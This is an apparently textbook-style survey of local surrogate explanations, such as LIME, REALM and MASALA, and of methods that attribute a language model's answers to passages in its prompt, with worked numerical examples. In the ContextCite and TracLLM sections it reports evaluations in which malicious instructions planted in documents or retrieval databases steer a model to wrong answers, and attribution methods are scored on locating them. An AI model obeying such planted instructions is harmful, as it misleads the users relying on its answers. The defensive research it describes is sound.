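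In *MASALA*, Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues measured the disagreement by explaining each prediction ten times. Their score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the normalised coefficients, so identical explanations score 1. For a recurrent neural network that predicted the air temperature at Heathrow Airport, LIME scored 0.54 at a neighbourhood width of 0.1 and 0.94 at a width of 1. For a decision-tree-based model of aircraft engine life, the score went from 0.84 to 0.73, with a low of 0.63 in between. So widening the neighbourhood doesn't reliably make LIME more stable.

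Taking more samples makes the runs agree, but only on the value the method converges to, which may be wrong. In the example with a slope of 10, unlimited samples at a width of 0.5 would give −1.1 every time.

### The exact linear pieces of a ReLU network

Networks built from ReLU units, a common type, have an exact local linear model that requires no sampling. A ReLU unit is off when its weighted sum is negative, in which case it outputs zero. Otherwise it is on and outputs the sum. As long as no unit switches between on and off, every layer is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant), and so is the whole network.

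For example, suppose a network computes

f = 2 · ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − 1)

At (2, 0) both units are on, so f = 2(x1 + x2) − (x1 − 1) = 1 + x1 + 2x2. This formula is exact throughout the region where both units are on. At (0.5, 0) only the first unit is on, so f = 2x1 + 2x2. The two remaining combinations give f = 1 − x1 and f = 0, so the two units produce four regions.

For a network with one hidden layer, input weights W1 and output weights W2, the slopes in the region containing x* are W2DW1, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Deeper networks repeat the multiplication for each layer. In both cases, the slopes are the gradient at x*.

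The problem is that a network can have a very large number of regions. In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) quote an upper bound that grows like m^(dL), where m is the number of units in the widest layer, d is the number of features and L is the number of hidden layers. They trained a network to predict California house values from 8 features, using two hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, so m^(dL) is 256^16, or about 10^38. The true number of regions is no doubt far smaller, but they had only about 13,000 training examples, so nearly every house could be in its own region. An exact formula that applies only to one house and inputs very close to it is little help in understanding how the network values houses in general, or even what it would predict if this house had another bedroom.

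### Grouping inputs into shared regions

REALM, which Cheng and colleagues published in September 2026, merges these regions into a manageable number. They first train a second network, with one wide hidden layer, to imitate the original, because a single layer creates far fewer regions. They then group inputs that produce similar on-off patterns in the hidden units into "regimes", and fit a linear model in each. Each prediction is a weighted average of these models, though one model usually gets most of the weight. A separate logistic regression describes which features place an input in which regime.

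The table compares REALM with an ordinary linear model and the original network on three datasets. The first two rows report root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better. The third reports AUC, a measure of how well a model separates the classes, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Regimes | Linear model | REALM | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals (RMSE) | 50 | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 |
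| California house values (RMSE) | 150 | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 |
| Forest cover type (AUC) | 30 | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 |

REALM closes between 45% and 70% of the gap between the linear model and the network. The regimes alone don't account for this improvement. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the linear model in each regime with a constant, performance fell on all three datasets and on three image datasets.

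On the bike data, the error was lowest with 10 regimes, at 134.7, and rose as more were added. Cheng and colleagues explain that smaller regimes can follow the network's curves more closely, but each has fewer examples to fit. They also say that a small change in the input is more likely to move it into a different regime.

The explanations also remain long. With 150 regimes and 8 features, the California model has 1,200 slopes, and hardly any are zero. A feature's slope can also change sign between regimes. The slope for house age is 0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another. This could reflect a real difference between neighbourhoods, but it means that no single number can summarise the effect of age.

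REALM has a more basic limitation as an explanation of the original network. The boundaries of its regimes come from a network, but it fits the linear models inside them mainly to the true labels, and uses the network's predictions only for extra examples in small regimes. The published scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity, so they do not show how closely REALM's outputs follow the original network's.

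Anwar and colleagues' method, MASALA, needs no access to the units inside the model. For each feature, it compares the values in the training data with the model's predictions and divides the feature's range into intervals where the relationship looks linear. To explain an input, it collects the training examples that fall in the same interval as the input on every feature and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for them.

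MASALA involves no randomness once the stretches are fixed, so it scored a perfect 1.00 for consistency. This is a weak reason to prefer it, because LIME would score the same with a fixed random seed.

Anwar and colleagues also measured the gap between surrogate and model at the explained input, averaged over 20 inputs. On the engine data, MASALA's average gap was 35.9, against 67.0 for the best LIME setting. LIME's gap was the same, 70.8, at its three narrowest widths, which suggests that those fits had failed in some way and that the comparison overstates MASALA's advantage. On the Heathrow data, the average gap was 0.0 for LIME at its narrowest width and 0.50 for MASALA. But a flat line through the model's prediction would also have a gap of zero, so this measure can't be used to judge whether the slopes are right.

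Looking at one feature at a time can also hide interactions. If a model predicts 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2, and x2 is symmetric around zero and independent of x1, the predictions follow a straight trend when plotted against x1 alone, even though the slope in x1 varies with x2. MASALA could then treat the whole range of x1 as one linear stretch and return something close to a global surrogate.

### Sampling nearby and letting the surrogate bend

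Shrestha and colleagues change two parts of LIME. First, they draw inputs directly from a ball around x*, whereas LIME draws them from everywhere and gives distant ones less weight. They pick a random direction, then a random distance according to the chosen width. Second, they replace the linear model with MARS, a piecewise-linear model that sums terms such as max(0, x1 − t) and max(0, t − x1). These terms let the slope in x1 change at t, which the algorithm chooses from the data. The model can also include products of such terms to capture interactions.

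They tested the method on five datasets with three types of model, including a neural network, at six widths. On average, its RMSE against the model's predicted probabilities was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an older method that uses the same sampling but a linear surrogate, was already 47% better than LIME, so most of the improvement came from better sampling and the rest from the piecewise surrogate. For the neural network trained on a wine dataset, the linear surrogate was slightly better at a width of 0.1, with an error of 0.007 against 0.008. At LIME's default width, the piecewise surrogate had the lower error, 0.202 against 0.273.

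Even the gain from sampling is probably overstated. In one setting, LIME's error on probabilities was 0.848, though always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. LIME must have been extrapolating badly to the points on which Shrestha and colleagues scored it, so the percentages partly reflect a mismatch between the fitting and scoring inputs.

A piecewise surrogate is also harder to interpret, since a feature can have several slopes and share terms with other features. If a linear surrogate with good sampling is accurate enough at the width of interest, there is little reason to give up its single coefficient per feature.

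### Making the surrogate match the prediction

A linear surrogate fitted by least squares may not match the model's prediction at the input it explains. For example, the Gaussian fit to f(x) = x² at zero is a flat line at height σ², although f(0) = 0. KernelSHAP avoids this gap but usually gives every feature a nonzero coefficient. In September 2026, Koriche and colleagues proposed surrogates that have at most k nonzero coefficients and are "anchored", meaning that they exactly equal f at the explained input x*.

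They describe a loan applicant who receives an interest rate of 8%. With k = 2, the explanation is that a low ratio of debt to income takes 3 points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11. These contributions add up to the actual rate, so the applicant can see where all of it came from.

Their method first converts every feature into yes-or-no statements, then creates nearby inputs by flipping each statement with a fixed probability. They judge an explanation by its relevance error, which is the average of (f(z) − f(x*))²/4 over the nearby inputs z for which the surrogate gives the same output as for x*. With classes coded as −1 and 1, this is the share of those inputs that the network classifies differently from x*.

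Minimising this error directly is computationally intractable for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the ordinary squared error between g and f, also divided by 4. They prove that the relevance error of an anchored surrogate is at most (1 + r)^k times this squared error, where r is the probability of flipping a statement divided by the probability of keeping it. With k = 5 and a flipping probability of 27%, the factor is 4.8. In their experiments, the relevance error was never more than twice the squared error for their own methods.

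They compared an exact solver, a faster approximate algorithm and LIME on 160 predictions by neural networks, ten from each of 16 datasets, with k = 5 and 5,000 samples. LIME's linear model never exactly matched the network's prediction at the explained input. The average gap ranged from 0.03 on one dataset to 0.78 on another, on a scale where predictions run from −1 to 1. LIME often had a lower squared error over the neighbourhood, which is possible because it does not have to satisfy the anchoring condition. But its relevance error was typically 1.3 times that of the exact solver, and on a credit approval dataset it was six times as high (0.043 against 0.007).

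On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, both anchored methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. The approximate algorithm was nearly as good as the exact solver and took at most 0.14 seconds per explanation. The exact solver often hit its two-minute limit on datasets with more than about 150 yes-or-no features.

These results are better evidence about which features the method selects than about their coefficients. The surrogate gives the same output for z and x* only if they agree on every feature with a nonzero coefficient, unless some of the coefficients cancel. Without such cancellation, the relevance error depends on which five features the method selected, and doubling one of their coefficients would not change it.

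## Attributing a language model's output to parts of its prompt

Language models often answer questions from documents in the prompt, such as search results or a contract. To find out which passages led to an answer, analysts can fit a local surrogate much as they would for tabular data. Each feature indicates whether a sentence or passage is in the prompt (1) or deleted (0), and f is the log-odds of the model's original answer. A passage's coefficient measures how much its presence raises those log-odds.

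### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced this approach for text that a language model has generated. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep each sentence of the context with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and delete the rest.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and compute the probability of the original response. The model writes nothing new. The probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or parts of words).
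3. Convert this probability to log-odds, y.
4. Repeat for n random deletions, then fit a linear model with the Lasso.

The Lasso chooses an intercept b and coefficients βj that minimise

(1/2n) Σ (yi − b − Σ βjvij)² + 0.01 Σ |βj|

where vij is 1 if sample i keeps sentence j. Unlike LIME's ridge penalty, this one sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

A few samples can be enough for a context with many sentences if only a few of those sentences matter. If k sentences matter out of d, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to k log d. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 samples for a question about the weather in Antarctica whose context had 98 sentences. That is too few for ordinary least squares, but only two sentences mattered much, and the effect of deleting both was nearly the sum of their separate effects.

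Attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the response, although the runs can be done in parallel. The same runs can be used to attribute every sentence of the response. To attribute one sentence, the analyst uses its probability given the prompt and the earlier part of the response.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives all samples equal weight, so the coefficients describe a sentence's effect when about half of the context is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried KernelSHAP's weights, but the sentences they identified that way had less influence on the response.

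ContextCite was tested by deleting the one, three or five sentences it scored highest and measuring how far the log-probability of the response fell. With 32 samples, it did better than gradients and text similarity. Attention weights, which measure how strongly the model links one token to another, came close on Llama-3-8B but did much worse on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite could also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. For one type of attack, it ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases. On two sets of about 20 prompts each, it did so 90% and 85% of the time.

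The coefficients show which sentences led to a statement, not which ones support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence can get a high coefficient even though it contradicts the statement. If a response states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement may get no attribution to the context, because it follows from the first. Deleting a sentence can also change what the remaining text means, for example by removing the name that "he" refers to.

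### Passages that repeat the same fact

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear fit can fail when many sentences contain the same information. An invented case with three passages shows how. Passages A and B both state that a warranty lasts 24 months, and passage C describes the packaging. A user asks how long the warranty lasts, and the model answers "24 months". The log-odds of this answer are 3 if the prompt contains A, B or both, and −3 if it contains neither. With a and b equal to 1 when the passage is present,

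f = −3 + 6(a + b − ab)

Leave-one-out tests each passage by deleting it alone. Deleting only A or only B changes nothing because the other is still there. All three passages therefore score zero, although deleting A and B together cuts the probability of the answer from 95% to 5%.

Least squares over all eight combinations of passages, without the Lasso penalty, gives g = −1.5 + 3a + 3b. This divides the credit equally between A and B and correctly gives C none. It also correctly predicts that deleting both A and B lowers the log-odds by 6. But it predicts that deleting only one of them lowers the log-odds by 3, when in fact the log-odds don't change.

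Now suppose that the answer needs both passages. A states that the warranty lasts as long as the battery guarantee, and B states that the battery guarantee lasts 24 months. Then f = −3 + 6ab, and least squares gives g = −4.5 + 3a + 3b. The coefficients are the same as before, so the reader cannot tell from them whether either passage is enough or both are necessary. Deleting one passage distinguishes the two cases, because the log-odds stay the same in the first and fall by 6 in the second.

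With more copies of the fact, the credit starts to shrink. A copy affects the output only in samples that omit all the others, so with r copies each coefficient is 6/2^(r−1).

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Least squares | Shapley value | Each passage alone | R² of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.43 |
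| 5 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.16 |

Shapley values always add up to the full 6, but with five copies the least-squares coefficients add up to less than 2. Small samples make this worse, because only one random deletion in 32 removes all five copies. With 32 samples, there is a 36% chance that none of them removes all five and the answer never changes. ContextCite would then give every passage a score of zero.

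Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out a few deletions to check the surrogate's fit. This would usually expose a problem with two copies, but it is much less reliable with five. With five copies, there is a 73% chance that every one of ten held-out samples would contain at least one copy, leaving no change for the surrogate to mispredict.

One of their examples may involve this problem. They gave Llama-3-8B an encyclopedia article about the Australian politician Sir Robert Askin and asked which party he represented. The highest score for any sentence was only 0.04, which could mean that the model knew the answer from its training or that the article gave it several times.

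### Planted text in long prompts

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested several attribution methods on prompts that resemble the five-copy case. They took 100 documents from each of three datasets, averaging about 11,000 to 18,000 words, and divided them into 100-word passages. They then inserted the same malicious instruction, which told the model to give a particular wrong answer, at five random places. In a second experiment, they planted five false texts in a database from which a search step retrieved 50 passages per question. One planted text was generally enough to produce the wrong answer. They used each method to identify the five passages most responsible for that answer.

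Their own method, TracLLM, searches for these passages in stages. It divides the prompt into groups, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half, until only single passages remain. It scores each group in three ways (alone, by leave-one-out and by Shapley values) and uses the highest score. For the Shapley values, it adds the groups in random orders and averages only the largest 20% of each group's effects, because a passage may matter only in certain combinations.

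The table shows precision (the share of named passages that contained planted text) and the time per answer for Llama-3.1-8B. MuSiQue is one of the three document datasets, and NQ is a set of search questions.

| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Seconds | Precision, NQ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| ContextCite, 500 samples | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
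| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4 | 0.87 | 2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

Leave-one-out did worst and testing each passage alone did very well, as the warranty example suggests. On MuSiQue, testing each passage alone matched TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time. The lower score for Shapley values came mostly from too little sampling. Using four times as many random orders raised their score to 0.95 but took over half an hour per answer.

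Testing each passage on its own fails when the answer depends on a combination of passages. Wang and colleagues planted one passage stating that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea" and another telling the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. They scored passages by the similarity between the new and original outputs instead of by a probability. On GPT-4o-mini, testing each passage on its own found 14% of the planted text, while TracLLM found 95%. They also prove that TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage, both when any one of them is enough and when all of them are necessary, provided it is allowed to name that many.

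This is a good reason to use TracLLM when nobody knows how the passages work together. But precision only measures whether a method finds the planted text, so a passage's coefficient could be sixteen times too small without lowering precision, as long as the passage still ranked in the top five.

### How many runs leave-one-out needs

Leave-one-out needs one run per feature, which takes a lot of compute if every word of a long prompt is a feature. An earlier method, AttriBoT, saves time by reusing stored computations, scoring groups of features first and using smaller models, but it does not guarantee accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (November 2026) that under certain conditions the number of runs need not grow with the number of features.

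The method gradually removes parts of the prompt. Each part i has a weight wi, which is 0 when the part is fully present and 1 when it is deleted, and the weights act on the model's attention. The log-probability of the answer is then a smooth function of the weights, so a Taylor series around the full prompt can approximate it. A single gradient computation gives the linear term for every part. To estimate the higher-order terms, the algorithm changes all the weights together in a random direction and records how the gradient changes. Averaging over many random directions separates the terms that belong to each part. For the few parts whose estimates are least certain, the algorithm deletes each part and reruns the model.

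The guarantee requires the function to be stable, which means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. To estimate all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, the algorithm then needs a number of runs proportional to

√(log(1/ε)) / ε

or one run per part, if that is fewer. Halving the error therefore slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

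Because of that constant, their proof uses more than 8,000 random directions for ε = 1/16 and a 10% chance of failure, so the guarantee saves nothing on prompts with fewer parts than that. Far fewer directions may be enough in practice. They tried eight at a time on Llama-3.2-1B with a prompt of 12 passages, and the estimated terms shrank over the first four orders. They describe this as a proof of concept and note that deleting the 12 passages one by one may be faster.

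Redundancy remains a problem. In the warranty example, the true leave-one-out values of A and B are zero, so an algorithm that computes them with less compute still attributes none of the output to either passage. The method also needs the model's gradients, which companies do not provide for closed models.

### Using a small model to narrow the search

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of features before querying an expensive model. It first applies LIME to a small open model, keeping the highest-scoring paragraphs and then the highest-scoring sentences within them. It uses the expensive model only to score the words in these sentences, and leaves the rest of the document unchanged in the prompt.

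The Focus-LIME paper tested the method on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as the expensive models. For each explanation, it deleted the top-ranked words and measured how much the probability of the original answer fell, averaged over deletions of 1 to 100 words. On the contracts, Focus-LIME produced an average fall of 0.48 for GPT-4o. The average fall was exactly 0 for ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples and for explanations taken entirely from the small model with 10,000 samples.

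The scores of exactly zero for both alternatives, on both datasets and both models, are surprising. They could plausibly arise because 1,000 samples are too few to rank thousands of words, but a mistake in those runs could also explain them. A version of Focus-LIME that used no small model is a more useful comparison. It scored 0.49, so the small model seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, though Liu and colleagues do not report how many calls it saved.

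Keeping the rest of the document fixed also creates a new risk when facts are repeated. In the warranty example, if the small model selects passage A but not B, B stays in every sample. The answer therefore never changes, so A gets a coefficient of zero however many samples the analyst takes.

### When an open model can explain a closed one

Many closed models do not return the probabilities that ContextCite needs, and running them repeatedly costs money. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) calls the closed model only once, to get its answer. A small open model, Qwen-8B, then computes how likely that answer is when different parts of the prompt are deleted, and a linear model fitted to its results gives the attributions.

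They labelled by hand the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. Their method reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.51 against these labels. gSMILE, a similar method that queries the closed model for every sample, reached 0.37. They also compared their sampling scheme with leave-one-out on questions with several supporting sentences. With 9 to 11 sentences, their scheme scored 0.46 and leave-one-out scored 0.27. They chose the best sampling settings on the same questions, so these results probably overstate their method's performance somewhat.

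A larger problem is that the labels show which words people consider important, and GPT-4o-mini may have relied on different ones. Checking this would require deleting words and querying GPT-4o-mini again, which Picov and Goru did not do.

In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested the assumption directly. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each model, they recorded the log-odds of "yes" and how much deleting each sentence of the prompt changed them. They then calculated the squared correlation between each pair of models, which is the R² of a straight-line fit.

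Median agreement between open and closed models was 0.67 for the log-odds but only 0.40 for the effects of deletions. Random variation does not explain the lower figure, since repeated measurements had an agreement of at least 0.91. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words, the median agreement on effects across all pairs fell from 0.45 to 0.17.

Part of the gap between the two measures arises because capable models tend to give the same correct answers. When the correct answer was yes, the medians across all pairs were 0.50 for the log-odds and 0.43 for the effects. When it was no, they were 0.41 and 0.43. Agreement on answers is therefore a poor reason to trust an open model's attributions, and similar attention patterns are an even poorer one. Attention patterns were nearly identical across the open models, but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's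 deletion effects.

The explanations carried over much better when one sentence of the passage strongly supported the answer. Chlenski and colleagues checked how often Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, it did so 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a count of shared words and 29% for random choice. In the other two-thirds, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. The pattern was similar for six target models and when Llama 3.1-8B replaced Qwen.

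Repeated facts may explain some of this difference. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting only one has almost no effect, and small differences between the models can decide which sentence ranks first. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when its explanations would carry over. Anyone explaining a closed model this way should therefore delete the top-ranked sentences from the closed model's own prompt, both one at a time and together, and see whether its answer changes.

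## Turning coefficients into a measure of feature importance

Once an analyst has fitted a surrogate, the usual next step is to rank the features by importance. There are several ways to do this, and each can put a different feature first. Suppose a surrogate for a lender's network gives the predicted chance of default, in percentage points, as

g = 26.6 + 8 · missed − 0.5 · history − 0.2 · income

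Here "missed" is 1 if the borrower missed a payment in the past year and 0 otherwise, "history" is the length of their credit history in years, and "income" is in thousands of pounds. Among the lender's borrowers, 5% have missed a payment. Credit histories average 10 years with a standard deviation of 4, and incomes average £35,000 with a standard deviation of £15,000. The three features are uncorrelated. One applicant has missed no payments, has a credit history of 2 years and earns £38,000, so g is 18, compared with an average of 15.

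| Feature | Coefficient | Coefficient × standard deviation | Contribution for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 8 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Credit history | −0.5 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Income | −0.2 | −3.0 | −0.6 |

The contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

A borrower who wonders how a missed payment would change their score needs the coefficient, 8. An auditor who wants to know why the surrogate's predictions differ between borrowers needs the middle column. Because the features are uncorrelated, the squares of its entries add up to the variance of g, and income accounts for 56% of it. The applicant probably wants to know why their own risk is above average, and the last column shows that the reason is their short credit history.

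### Units and standardisation

Raw coefficients depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in pounds, the income coefficient would be −0.0002, but the predictions would stay the same. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a real example, a linear model that predicts the horsepower of 297 cars. Its coefficients are 2.466 per mile per hour of top speed, −13.13 per metre of length and 0.063 per cubic centimetre of engine size. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature gives absolute values of 68.4, 5.8 and 91.8 horsepower. Length has by far the largest coefficient but the smallest effect on differences between cars, while engine size has the smallest coefficient and the largest effect.

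If the surrogate has no penalty, standardising the features before the fit gives the same numbers as multiplying each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation afterwards. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) points out a disadvantage of standardising, which is that readers can no longer see the effect of a change in the feature's natural units. Both versions are easy to report.

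Standardisation also favours numerical features over rare yes-or-no ones. A missed payment has a standard deviation of only 0.22 because few borrowers have one. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, adopt a convention, based on work by the statistician Andrew Gelman, that compares a switch from no to yes with a change of two standard deviations in a numerical feature. In the lender's case this gives 8 for a missed payment, 6 for income and 4 for credit history, so the missed payment ranks first again. This convention measures how much a feature matters when it changes, whereas scaling by the standard deviation also reflects how often the feature differs between borrowers.

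Another measure divides each coefficient by its standard error, which *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) calls a natural choice for linear models. With uncorrelated features and the usual standard errors, this ranks features in the same order as coefficient times standard deviation. But the ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs used to fit the surrogate, which the analyst can choose freely.

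### The baseline for a contribution

Feature j's contribution is β_j(x_j − b_j), where b_j is its baseline value. The table shows the same applicant's contributions calculated from three baselines. The last baseline is an invented typical approved borrower with no missed payments, a 12-year credit history and earnings of £45,000.

| Baseline | Prediction at the baseline | Missed payment | Credit history | Income |
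|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 26.6 | 0 | −1.0 | −7.6 |
| Average borrower | 15.0 | −0.4 | +4.0 | −0.6 |
| Typical approved borrower | 11.6 | 0 | +5.0 | +1.4 |

Each row adds up to 18, but the credit history lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the other two. Zero is a poor baseline here because hardly anyone has no income. Someone who was refused a loan would probably find the comparison with approved borrowers most useful. "Level importance", which Grömping describes as the raw coefficient times the feature's mean, also uses a baseline of zero. It measures the average contribution from that baseline, so it changes if we measure temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

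These contributions explain the surrogate's prediction. If the network itself gives this applicant a 21% risk, 3 percentage points remain unexplained, and the analyst should report them alongside the contributions.

Some local surrogates have a built-in baseline. For images, LIME divides the picture into regions and replaces some at random with a reference, such as black or the region's average colour. If the network were linear, each region's coefficient would already be a contribution measured from that reference. With a black reference, a black region would get a coefficient of zero because replacing it changes nothing, even if the network relied on the region being black. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows that LIME's explanations change with the reference.

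### Categories and their reference level

A linear model can't multiply a coefficient by "self-employed", so analysts give each category its own yes-or-no column. They usually leave out one category, called the reference level, and each remaining coefficient measures the difference from it. Suppose that, compared with permanent employees, the predicted risk is 3 points higher for temporary workers and 5 points higher for the self-employed. If the analyst makes the self-employed the reference, the coefficients become −5 for permanent employees and −2 for temporary workers. The coefficient for temporary work changes sign, but the predictions stay the same.

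It is therefore a mistake to rank the coefficients of individual levels against other features. Rousseeuw instead combines all levels of a categorical feature into one term and takes the standard deviation of that term. If 70% of borrowers are permanent employees, 20% are temporary and 10% are self-employed, the term's standard deviation is 1.8 points whichever level is the reference.

### Log-odds and probabilities

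If the surrogate is a logistic regression, the features' contributions add up on the log-odds scale. In one of Rousseeuw's examples, a logistic regression predicts whether a loan will succeed. The average log-odds are 0.96, which corresponds to a probability of 72%. For one hypothetical application, the purpose of the loan adds 1.03, the applicant's age adds 0.42, the length of the loan subtracts 0.47, and four smaller contributions bring the total to 2.09, a probability of 89%.

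The rise from 72% to 89% is harder to divide among the features. Adding the contribution of age first raises the probability by 7.5 points, while adding it last raises it by only 4.8 because the probability is already closer to 1. It is best to rank the features by log-odds and give probabilities only for specific comparisons, such as the applicant's probability at their actual age and at the average age.

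Fitting an ordinary linear model to the probabilities avoids log-odds, but the surrogate can then give impossible values. The lender's equation gives a risk of −3.4% for a borrower with no missed payments, a 20-year credit history and an income of £100,000. Burger found that 18% of such surrogates' outputs on held-out data fell outside the range from 0 to 1 when LIME's own sampling generated the inputs.

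### Sign and magnitude

A ranking by absolute value omits the direction of each effect, so readers need the signs as well. They also need to know how the analyst coded the features, because a coefficient of −0.1 for "not a union member" means the same as +0.1 for "union member". According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's standard display for images highlights the regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five, and showing the negative ones is optional. A region that strongly lowers the predicted probability could therefore be missing from the display.

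Positive and negative contributions also cancel when an analyst averages them over many people. If the baseline is the average borrower, every feature's contributions average to exactly zero, however important the feature is. The analyst should instead average their absolute values or use their standard deviation.

### How the surrogate's own penalty changes the ranking

Many surrogates include a ridge or Lasso penalty on their coefficients, which is separate from any penalty used to train the network. The surrogate penalty's effect is simplest when the features are standardised and uncorrelated. Let b be a coefficient fitted without the penalty and γ the penalty's strength. Minimising the average squared error plus γ times the sum of squared coefficients gives the ridge coefficient b/(1 + γ). Minimising half the average squared error plus γ times the sum of absolute coefficients gives the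 Lasso coefficient, which is b moved towards zero by γ, or zero if b is within γ of zero.

In the lender's example, the standardised coefficients are 3.0 for income, 2.0 for credit history and 1.7 for a missed payment, ignoring signs. A ridge penalty with γ = 1 halves all three and preserves their order. A Lasso penalty with γ = 1.8 leaves 1.2, 0.2 and 0. The zero is misleading, because a missed payment would raise the predicted risk by 8 points. The Lasso drops the feature because only 5% of borrowers have missed a payment, so leaving it out adds little to the average squared error. If half of the borrowers had missed a payment, the standardised coefficient would be 4.0 before the penalty and 2.2 after it, the largest of the three.

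Larsson and Wallin studied this effect in regressions on labels. In one simulation, 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no features affected the outcome, all equally strongly. Without rescaling, the Lasso consistently gave a coefficient of zero to the feature that was "yes" in 99% of cases. They show that dividing each yes-or-no feature by its variance removes this bias for the Lasso, and dividing by its standard deviation removes it for ridge. Both corrections make the estimates noisier. On triazines, a real chemical dataset, the five features with the largest Lasso coefficients after standardisation all got coefficients of zero when the features were divided by their maximum values instead.

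For local surrogates, shrinkage also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives the ridge coefficients for inputs drawn from a Gaussian neighbourhood. If every feature has standard deviation σ and the features are independent, each coefficient is the average gradient times σ²/(σ² + γ). For f = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 at the point where the gradient is (0.667, 0.905), a penalty of γ = 0.01 gives:

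| Width σ | Coefficients with the penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.66, 0.90) |
| 0.1 | (0.33, 0.45) |
| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.009) |

An analyst who narrowed the neighbourhood to get closer to the true gradient would end up with almost nothing.

LIME has a similar problem when its sample weights are small, because the penalty then outweighs the squared errors and shrinks the coefficients close to zero. Tan and colleagues calculate that with 20 image regions and a width of 0.25, removing a single region reduces a sample's weight to about 10⁻⁷, and removing half of them reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. These figures assume Euclidean distance. With cosine distance, another common choice, the same formula gives a weight of about 0.25 to a sample that keeps half the regions, so the penalty would shrink the coefficients much less.

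In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue that LIME does not need the ridge penalty, because the penalty is usually used to cope with noisy labels and a model's predictions contain no noise. This is a good argument when there are many more samples than features, but some penalty is necessary when there are fewer samples than features, as in ContextCite's Antarctica example. Either way, before concluding that the network ignores a feature with a coefficient of zero, the analyst should change that feature in a few inputs and see whether the network's output changes.

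### Sampling error and lack of fit

The bootstrap estimates how much the coefficients vary from one random set of inputs to another:

1. From the n inputs used for the fit, draw n at random with replacement, keeping each input together with the network's prediction.
2. Refit the surrogate and record its coefficients.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. For each coefficient, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

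The bootstrap requires no further runs of the network. The analyst can also report how often each feature ranked first, which is more informative than a single ranking when two features are close. A variant, the Bayesian bootstrap, gives every input a random weight instead of repeating some inputs and omitting others. *Interpretable Meta-Learning for Multi-Objective Chemical Search* (2026) uses it for linear surrogates and notes that it covers uncertainty from the data but not the limitations of the surrogate.

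This distinction matters because more inputs reduce only the sampling error, and even the best linear model can describe the network poorly. Suppose the network computes f = 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 and its inputs are independent standard normals. Going from 300 inputs to 30,000 cuts the standard error of each slope from about 0.10 to about 0.01, but the surrogate still omits x1x2. The 95% interval for the best linear model's slope on x1 is then about 0.98 to 1.02, yet raising x1 lowers the network's output for the 16% of inputs where x2 is below −1.

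Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, report the two kinds of uncertainty separately for LIME and KernelSHAP. They prove that as the number of samples grows, the uncertainty in the coefficients shrinks to zero while the error term approaches the linear model's lack of fit. They also estimate how many more samples are needed for an interval of a given width. For images of the digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a fixed number of samples would be too many for some images and too few for others.

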